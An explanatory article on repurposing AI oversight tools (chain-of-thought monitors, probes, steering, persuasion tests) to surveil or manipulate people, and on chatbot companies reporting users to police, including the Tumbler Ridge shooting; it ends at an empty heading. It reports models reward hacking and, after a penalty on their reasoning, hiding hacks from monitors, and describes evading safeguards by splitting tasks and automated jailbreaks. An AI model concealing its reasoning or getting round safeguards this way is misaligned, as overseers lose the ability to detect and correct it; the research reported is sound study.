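# Repurposing AI monitoring and steering tools to surveil or manipulate people

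## The tools, and how to judge whether they work on people

AI oversight means watching, testing and correcting AI systems so that they behave as their developers or users intend. Developers have built tools that read what a model writes while it works on a problem, score messages for signs of danger, measure or alter the numbers inside the model, or test how well it can change a person's mind. Most of these tools have an obvious second use on people. Software that spots deception in a model's written reasoning might also spot it in an employee's email, and a test that shows which messages persuade people is useful to anyone trying to sell them something.

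A tool is dual use when it can serve both a protective and a harmful purpose. For oversight tools, the harmful purposes that matter most are surveillance and manipulation. Surveillance is systematically watching people, or collecting records about them, in order to act on the result. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning rather than by giving reasons and evidence. Surveillance can be defensible. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of the risks of AI-assisted surveillance, gives the example of facial recognition that identifies fallen soldiers. Earlier research ties the harm of surveillance to particular settings, such as monitoring without consent, targeting political dissent, and penalties that follow automatically from a flag.

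A tool transfers to people when it, or the method or data behind it, also works on them. This is an empirical question, and the answer differs a good deal between tools.

### Four kinds of oversight tool

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer, mainly because this improves their performance. This text is called the chain of thought, and a chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that reads it and flags signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests might rig the tests instead. The finished code may not reveal this, but the reasoning often does because it contains the plan to cheat.

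OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors on 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. The monitors did very badly on one task, detecting reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model through its written reasoning. The model must need to reason in writing to solve hard problems, the writing must be in readable language, and it must match the computation that actually took place. The monitor must catch the harm, and reading the model's reasoning must reveal something that watching its actions alone would not. These conditions no longer hold as well as they did.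 In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar difficulties with their newest models.

A behavioural classifier is a model that scores messages or actions for a category, such as violent threats or requests for malware. The simplest version is an ordinary language model given instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Google DeepMind. It adds the user's text to a fixed prompt about cyber attacks and outputs a classification. If someone asks Gemini for help breaking into a company's network, the classifier flags the request and Google can block the reply.

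Such a classifier can miss an attack or flag an innocent request. The share of harmless cases it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. Both errors are hard to avoid in cyber security, because people who defend networks ask nearly the same questions as people who attack them. The classifier is also expensive, since checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

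Probes avoid most of that cost. While a neural network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to read out one property. The plainest kind, a linear probe, averages the activations over the whole text to get a list $\bar{x}$, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

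$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best separate examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. The probe then flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built were about as accurate as classifiers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got even better results by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones, fewer than one in ten, to the language model. Google has since put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

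More recent probes have outperformed some text classifiers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one for the company Reflection AI that updates its score at every word fragment, so it can raise an alarm halfway through a reply. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. A language model applying a written policy labelled the probe's training data, so "harmful" means harmful according to that policy.

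Someone using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that doesn't require this. One copy of a model turns an activation into a passage of plain text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic tested the method on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, and less than 3% of the time without it. The explanations are sometimes false and can include details that appear nowhere in the conversation. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of word fragments for every activation it reads.

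Activations can be changed as well as read. Activation steering changes what a model says by adding a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to its activations while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of its model Claude in which the activity for the Golden Gate Bridge was greatly amplified. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist recalls that it brought every conversation back to the bridge.

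Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used steering for a more serious job. They had three open models play hundreds of characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. Subtracting the average over all the characters from the activations of the model's normal, helpful manner gave them a direction $v$ that roughly measures how much the model is behaving like an assistant. They then applied this rule in several layers of the network:

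$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations $h$ point in the assistant direction. If it falls below a floor $\tau$, the rule adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back up to $\tau$; otherwise the rule changes nothing. In the two models tested this way, the rule cut harmful responses to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far from its usual manner that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Given the same user messages with the rule on, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The same vector can also be used to push a model away from the assistant direction, which made it more likely to take on other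 identities.

Persuasion evaluations test how far an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions. Unlike the other tools, they already measure people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which participants in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour, in some cases with real stakes. These evaluations are meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities for which it sets thresholds, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes these experiments as the foundation for its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

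Other persuasion evaluations measure only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that in August 2025 four prominent models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. A high attempt rate does not show that a model is good at persuading people.

### Three routes to people

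The simplest way to repurpose these tools is to use them unchanged. Users' words pass through the model, so a tool that monitors the model also monitors them. Kramár and colleagues studied only the model's inputs, so everything their probes scored represented something a user might type. Reflection AI's probe checks for harmful intent in users' requests as well as harmful conduct by the model. Steering affects people through the model's answers. A company that changes how its model talks about a subject changes what millions of users read about it, which is why Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe alignment methods as a toolkit for censors.

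Another route is to apply the method to data about people instead of to an AI system. A behavioural classifier is built from a category, some labelled examples, a language model and a threshold, and the text it classifies does not have to come from a chatbot. It can be run the same way on staff messages, school essays or social media posts, though it may not be accurate on them. The results of persuasion evaluations can also be reused, because a finding about which techniques shift beliefs is as useful to a campaign as to a safety team.

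The third route is to apply these tools to the brain, although much of the borrowing so far has gone from neuroscience to AI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that linear probes are essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists were already using on brain scans in 2006. Researchers adopted probes for artificial networks about a decade later. Another standard technique, which compares patterns of activity across many inputs, also began in brain research.

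Some researchers now use AI methods to study brain data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies methods for understanding AI models to networks that turn brain recordings into speech. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) cites experiments in which scientists built an artificial copy of a set of neural responses and used it to design images or sentences that activate the real neurons as strongly as possible. These experiments deserve more attention than the speech decoding because they offer a way to use a readable model to affect a living brain.

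### Why a model is an easier target than a person

Researchers developed most of these tools on artificial neural networks, which are much easier to study than brains. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of these networks, listed the reasons in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

Recording is easier in a neural network than in a brain. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and can look up the exact strength of every connection. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, has limited choice over which ones, and loses access to them when the animal dies or the volunteer leaves. Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong each connection is. Copies of a model are also identical, so a probe trained on one works on all of them, whereas each brain has its own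 neurons and a decoder may need to be fitted to each person.

A researcher can also return a model to exactly the state it was in before. Lu and colleagues replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and changed only whether steering was on, which made for a very clean comparison. Alfano and colleagues let an automated attacker return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach. Within 256 attempts per goal, it got a model to cooperate with 84 of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54 for an older attack method. Someone manipulating a person can't start over in this way, because the person remembers the last attempt. But anyone with a large enough audience can partly make up for this by testing different versions of a message on different people and keeping whichever works.

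Judging whether a tool works also requires knowing the right answer. The auditors in Anthropic's experiment were looking for a motive that Anthropic itself had planted. OpenAI's researchers use a milder version of this method, changing something in the model's environment and checking whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. In both cases, the researchers know the answer because they created it. This method is imperfect even for models, since an inserted flaw "need not resemble the errors models actually make", as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* warns.

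The problem is much worse for people. An employer who wants to detect disloyal staff can label emails only with a manager's opinion of each writer's loyalty, so a classifier trained on those labels will learn to predict the manager's opinion rather than the writers' actual loyalty. The problem is smaller for facts that records eventually reveal, such as a person's age or whether they resigned within the year.

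Finally, researchers can edit a model however they like. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review of how the brain combines the senses, calls artificial networks "fully malleable" and recommends them for experiments that can't be done on living animals. Olah describes colleagues who removed the trees from a network's generated images by switching off particular neurons. Such edits don't need an ethics board's approval. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on and off in animals with light, but steering vectors have no ready counterpart for people. A company can instead steer the model that a person is talking to.

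These differences weaken some tools more than others. Probes and steering vectors depend on complete access to the target's internals, so they lose most of their power when the target is a person. A text classifier loses much less, because a written message is the same kind of input whether a person or a model wrote it. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* agrees that models are far easier to study than brains, since researchers can freeze them, reset them and run endless tests, but adds that they differ from brains in some fundamental ways. A tool's success on a model is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a person's brain.

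### The argument that no safety tool is safe by itself

The general worry about misuse owes a lot to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who argued in a 2024 essay that whether any technical advance in AI safety is safe depends on what society does with it. For example, an AI that reliably obeys its user will obey one who wants to build something dangerous, and better tools for understanding models help developers build stronger models sooner. Critch's examples are about reckless AI development and don't involve spying, but the reasoning extends to it fairly easily. Critch advised researchers to think concretely about who will receive their work and how the recipients will use it, but did not conclude that researchers should stop.

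"The alignment trap", a forum essay from the same year, applied the argument to politics. It asked which humans would be in control if safety means that humans can control AI. Dictators have always had to work through other people. Stalin could never be sure of his subordinates' loyalty, and the East German secret police relied on informants who might lie or change sides. Obedient machines would remove that limit on their power. The essay even suggested that researchers consider keeping some safety work private. Several readers objected that an AI nobody can control is hardly better than one the wrong people control. One reader argued that kinds of safety research differ greatly in how much they help someone seize power, and that demonstrations of AI's dangers hardly help with that at all.

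The standard reply to both essays is that almost any useful tool is dual use. Databases, cameras and telephones all help secret police. If the label applies to nearly everything, it doesn't help us judge a particular tool, and the useful question is how much that tool adds to what people could already do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* concedes that a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without the chatbot's help.

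The reply is sound, but people often apply it too quickly. "They could do it anyway" usually describes what is possible, whereas surveillance has often been limited by the time and money it takes. The East German police could already read any person's letters, but each letter took up an officer's time, so they could not read everyone's. A tool that only makes an existing ability ten thousand times cheaper can still change how many people are watched.

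### Five questions to ask of any tool

How much a tool adds depends on several things that are easy to run together. It helps to take them separately.

1. What access does the tool need? A text classifier needs only the text. A probe needs activations, which are available to whoever runs the model, and that means anyone at all if the model's weights are public. A brain decoder needs a device on or inside somebody's head.
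2. Are there known right answers to train it on? Without them the tool may still produce confident scores, but nobody can find out how often it is wrong.
3. Does it give a means of changing behaviour, or only of observing it? A probe observes and steering changes. The line blurs in practice, because people who know that someone is watching often behave differently, and because an official may act on the flag.
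4. What could the same actor do without it? The answer has to cover price and scale as well as bare possibility.
5. Who holds it, and can the person affected object? The same classifier is one thing at a company whose users can appeal or leave, and another in the hands of a police force.

The answers are mixed for the probes in Gemini. Google runs the model, so it has the access it needs. It also has labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests, so it can estimate the probes' error rates, although Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones. The probe itself only observes, but a high score can trigger a block. Without the probe, Google could use a language model for the same job, but this would cost far more, and Google would probably check fewer conversations. A user who gets a refusal may have no way of knowing that a probe was involved,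 which would make it hard to object. An employer who wanted to screen staff email could not use a probe in the same way, because a human author has no activations to read. The employer would need a text classifier, which is slower and more expensive, but which anyone can build from a language model and a page of instructions.

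## From reading a model's reasoning to reading people's private writing

Classifiers often reveal the most when run on text that the writer never meant to share. Drafts, diaries and private messages might show what people intend before they act. Chain-of-thought monitoring already reads AI models' reasoning in a similar way, often with good results. Whether a similar method would work on people depends on why it works on models.

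### Why a model's written reasoning gives it away

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for monitoring a model's reasoning. The monitor, often a less capable model than the one it watches, reads the reasoning along with other relevant information, such as the model's actions. If it flags something, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review. The signs of misbehaviour are often blatant. For example, models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

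Models write such things down partly because they have to. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each word fragment through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and a result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A calculation with too many steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. The model mostly uses words as people do because it has learned from so much human writing, though it could in principle use them as a private code.

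Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, and they trust it less than necessity, where a model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, because a model with a reason to hide its thinking could stop writing it down when it doesn't need to.

Developers usually reward these models only for the final answer, so the models are under little pressure to make their reasoning look good. The reasoning can then contain things the models have learned to keep out of their answers, such as a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies worried about their reputation might start training the reasoning to look safe.

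A model's reasoning can contain evidence that its answer lacks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times before writing each word fragment. The researchers put a cue in the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell that it had affected the answer. As in OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that saw only the model's actions did much worse than monitors that could read its reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more loops led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned the cue, though the reasoning still did. The prompt had asked for a brief explanation with the answer. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

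Looping also weakens the argument from necessity, because the model can do more work before it has to write anything down. Davies and Bearman note press reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

Even readable reasoning can mislead. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which this happens:

- The model settles on an answer first and then makes up a justification. Researchers test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
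- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance suffers as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning. If performance drops, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

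All three tests require an experimenter who can change the input or the reasoning and run the model again.

### Drafts, diaries, keystrokes and messages

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes two measures that are also useful for human writing. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the writer needed to reach the result. A diary usually has good legibility but very poor coverage, because people can decide to resign, leave a marriage or commit a crime without writing a word. Nobody can read unwritten thoughts, except with experimental devices that decode inner speech.

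Some complex tasks are exceptions. Few people can do a company's accounts or write a long computer program in their heads, so the working papers for these tasks record much of the reasoning. Groups planning something together are another exception. They have to communicate, and if the members live far apart, much of the plan will pass through their messages. Those messages are closer to a chain of thought than a diary is, because the plan depends on them.

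A diary is also less closely tied to action than a model's reasoning is. Some people write to plan, but others write to complain, exaggerate, or get rid of a feeling they have no intention of acting on. A violent sentence in a diary could come from any of these motives. Researchers can delete a sentence from a model's reasoning and rerun the model to see whether it mattered, but they can't do this with a diarist.

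Drafts look more promising, since they come before the finished message just as a model's reasoning comes before its answer. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and counted the times someone typed at least a few characters into a box and didn't post them within ten minutes. They found that 71% of users did this at least once. They recorded that users had typed something, but not what they typed. A company that kept the words would have a huge collection of remarks that people had decided not to make.

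Deleted text doesn't necessarily show what people really think, because deleting a sentence is also part of thinking. Someone who types an insult and removes it has reconsidered, and a monitor that flags the insult penalises them for something they chose not to do. A model's reasoning can also include rejected plans, so a good monitor has to check what the model went on to do.

Keystroke timing is more useful for identifying people than for inferring their intentions. *TypeNet* (2021), by Acien and colleagues, used typing records from 168,000 people to train a network that recognises a typist by rhythm alone. When the network compared a new sample of 50 keystrokes with five earlier ones, its equal error rate on ordinary keyboards was 2.2%, meaning it could be set to wrongly accept 2.2% of impostors and wrongly reject 2.2% of genuine typists. Such a system could link two accounts to the same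 person, but it wouldn't reveal what that person was planning.

Mistakes also do more harm when the software monitors people. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful when asking the model for another attempt takes few resources. A developer loses a few seconds when the monitor flags a harmless action, but an employee whom the software wrongly flags may face an interview with a manager.

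### What happened when Google's training penalised the reasoning

So far the comparison has assumed that the writer doesn't respond to the reader, but scoring a model's reasoning can affect the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

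The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

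Reinforcement learning can produce this result even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. The penalty lowers the score of attempts that cheat and admit it in the reasoning, but not of attempts that cheat without mentioning it. Over thousands of attempts, training therefore favours silent cheating, and the penalty doesn't favour honest work unless honest work scores at least as well.

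The 61% figure measures vocabulary, not a fall in openly admitted cheating. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The calculation is rough because the three figures measure different things, but it suggests that much of the change was in how the model talked about cheating.

In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The evidence is limited, and the run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other models. The direction of the effect agrees with earlier research that Korbak and colleagues cite, and Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their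 reasoning.

Some models can also change their reasoning on request, an ability that researchers call controllability. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier models. Google judged that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at it than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for the length of the reasoning. This is limited reassurance because, as Cheng notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the standard test than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro because the test didn't exist yet. A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but it would probably need this ability to mislead a monitor.

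### People who know they are being watched

The best-known evidence on people comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, which showed how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) asked whether the revelations made people avoid sensitive topics. A chilling effect occurs when fear of being watched or punished puts people off doing something lawful.

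Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. The study followed monthly page views from the start of 2012 to August 2014 and fitted a model of this form:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is June 2013, and $D_t$ is 0 before the leaks and 1 after them. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures any sudden jump or drop, and $\beta_3$ measures any lasting change in the trend. Penney found a sudden drop of between 20% and 30%, depending on the measure, and a downward turn in the trend. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

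This is suggestive, but the design relies on a single event, so anything else that changed interest in terrorism around the same time could distort the result. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised traffic to some of these articles just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger. Readers were also moving to phones, and common counts of Wikipedia traffic from that period left out the mobile site. The comparison articles help correct for the move to phones more than for the bombing, because a bombing affects interest in some topics much more than others.

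Google search data show a similar pattern. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker studied searches for 282 terms in 11 countries, after asking people to rate how sensitive each term was. After the leaks, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Because the study compared many terms across several countries, a single news story is a less likely explanation. It is reasonable to believe that the leaks had some chilling effect, though its size is uncertain. Neither study followed individuals, so we can't tell from them whether people lost interest, looked elsewhere or switched to a tool that hid their activity.

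Workplaces offer evidence on people who are watched every day. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 independent samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance (correlation −0.01). Monitoring had a small correlation with stress (0.11), and the link held whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive.

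An average effect of zero can result from good and bad effects cancelling out, and performance is not the same as honesty. In another meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring was associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules, with a correlation of 0.09. This is evidence against the idea that watching people reliably makes them behave better, though it doesn't prove that monitored workers hide things.

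These findings are only partly similar to Google's. In Google's run, the penalty changed the model directly and didn't depend on the model detecting that something was reading its reasoning. People change what they write when they believe someone is reading it. The Snowden documents changed behaviour by revealing surveillance that had been going on for years, whereas a programme that stays secret has no chilling effect. People who wrongly think someone is reading their messages may also censor themselves.

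The remedy is therefore different for people. A developer can read a model's reasoning but keep it out of the training score, and the reasoning will stay about as informative as it was. An employer can promise to read messages but never act on them, but this works only if employees believe the promise, and they have good reason to doubt it. Developers can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that made models include more of the reasoning that mattered, which helped monitors predict the models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks. Any equivalent for people would depend on their cooperation.

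The harm is also different. Developers lose information when a model stops mentioning its shortcuts, but people who stop reading about terrorism or writing frankly to a friend give up something they were entitled to do. That is a loss even if the surveillance catches nobody and makes no mistakes.

### What ordinary writing reveals

People who hide their intentions may still reveal a good deal about themselves. Language models are much better at inferring facts about a writer than at inferring what the writer is thinking, and the writer often doesn't know which words revealed those facts.

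Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure this ability thoroughly, in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked models to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and location. GPT-4, then the best model, had the right answer as its first guess about 85% of the time and among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer never names the city, but the model could guess Melbourne because this unusual traffic manoeuvre is associated with it.

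Human labellers determined the right answers in this study by reading the profiles and, if needed, using a search engine. Their answers weren't checked against the users' own records. The 85% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human investigator on attributes for which the investigator found enough evidence. It doesn't mean that a model could identify the income of 85% of all Reddit users. The model's main advantage over the labellers was cost and speed. The researchers estimated that it did the work at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast.

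Facts about a person's life are easier to infer than their character. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's estimates of personality, based on Facebook posts, with the users' own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, so the estimates accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. That might be enough to make advertising to a million people slightly more effective, but it is far too weak for deciding whether a particular employee is disloyal.

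Both of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones are probably better at the task. Writers are not good at defending themselves against such inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States, who did only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer. When the participants rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. Replacing specific details with vaguer ones worked better, which makes sense if the clue is a fact, like the hook turn, rather than how someone phrases it.

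Enough facts of this kind can identify a person. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, including 125 with scientists, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used widely available models with web search to look for the research described in 24 of the scientists' interviews. The models linked six of the 24 to specific publications, which in some cases was enough to single out the interviewee. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that looked harmless.

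Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on a larger scale in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the identifying details, and gave what was left to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified about two thirds of them. It declined to name anyone in some cases, and when it did give a name, it was right about 90% of the time. This cost a few dollars per person.

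The agent's precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct, and even at 90% it could misidentify many people. If an investigator ran it on 10,000 anonymous accounts and it did equally well, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and about 740 wrongly, with no obvious way to tell which were which. It might well do worse, because people who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide and probably leave more clues than people who are. Some anonymous writers also have no public profile for the agent to find, so any name it gives for them will be wrong.

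People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In another experiment, the researchers split film discussions on Reddit into separate profiles and tried to match the ones that belonged to the same person. With the system set to 90% precision, it matched about 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and nearly half of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts a single anonymous complaint is much safer than someone who has written under the same pseudonym for years. But an employer who receives that complaint has a much easier problem than the researchers did, because the author is probably one of a few hundred employees whose emails are already on the company's servers.

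## Flagging users and reporting them to the police

AI companies usually know who wrote a message, because the writer has an account with them. A score from their classifiers for violent threats can therefore lead to sheriff's deputies visiting a user's home.

### From a message to the police

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to shoot his manager. He may mean it, or he may be venting or writing a crime novel. The company that runs the chatbot has to decide which, usually from text alone.

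Software does the initial flagging. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools for this, which include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. The document does not state how high a classifier's score must be to raise a flag, or how often the flags are wrong. OpenAI adds that some risks appear only over time, because a message that looks harmless alone can be worrying as part of a long conversation or across several conversations.

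A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation and looks for patterns in how the person has used the account. OpenAI includes this step because, it says, software may detect signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review, or decide that the user has broken the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI says it aims to cut off access immediately, close the person's other accounts and watch for new ones. The user can appeal.

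OpenAI investigates only a small number of cases further, rating the risk against structured criteria with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The criteria are flexible, so OpenAI may notify the police even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time.

Deciding whether to refer a user to the police is much harder than deciding whether to ban them, because the reviewer has to predict what the user will do next. For a ban, the reviewer only has to decide whether the user broke the company's rules, which depends mostly on what they wrote.

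Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had previously described its basic process for flagging users and reporting them to the police, following news coverage of violent incidents that included a murder-suicide in Connecticut. OpenAI has since automated more of its response. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

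Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). This wording is broader than OpenAI's, since it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent. In practice, Anthropic's reviewers could share much less than the policy allows. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) attributes a narrower standard to the company, under which it may share information in limited emergencies to prevent death or serious physical injury.

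### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned the user, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in a letter for not alerting the police.

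In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the case, the Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon (정호선, 2026) separates what OpenAI accepts from what the plaintiffs say. OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not notify the police, but not that this makes it liable, and the apology does not settle the matter.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders decided only to ban the account. They also say that ChatGPT, particularly GPT-4o, was a defective product because its design led it to accept and reinforce violent thoughts when it should have discouraged them. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. It denies that a particular executive took part in the decision.

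Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. The last point may be especially hard to prove because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. To prevent the shooting, a police visit in June 2025 would have had to change something lasting, such as the attacker's access to guns.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more followed on 2 September, including claims by students and staff for the psychological harm of living through the attack. On 21 September the province of British Columbia and the local school board sued Altman and four OpenAI entities. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the San Francisco court. Sharma is an independent analyst who discloses that he researched the case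 with Claude, which is made by an OpenAI competitor.

The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, though its complaint gives no total. It also wants the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. Its eight legal claims match, word for word, the first eight in a lawsuit that the education assistant's family filed in April. Sharma notes that this shows the plaintiffs coordinated their legal theories but doesn't indicate how strong their evidence is. The province has said it will amend its complaint once it has the chat logs. When Sharma wrote, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of the cases. It wants to argue them in British Columbia.

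### The woman who used Claude as a diary

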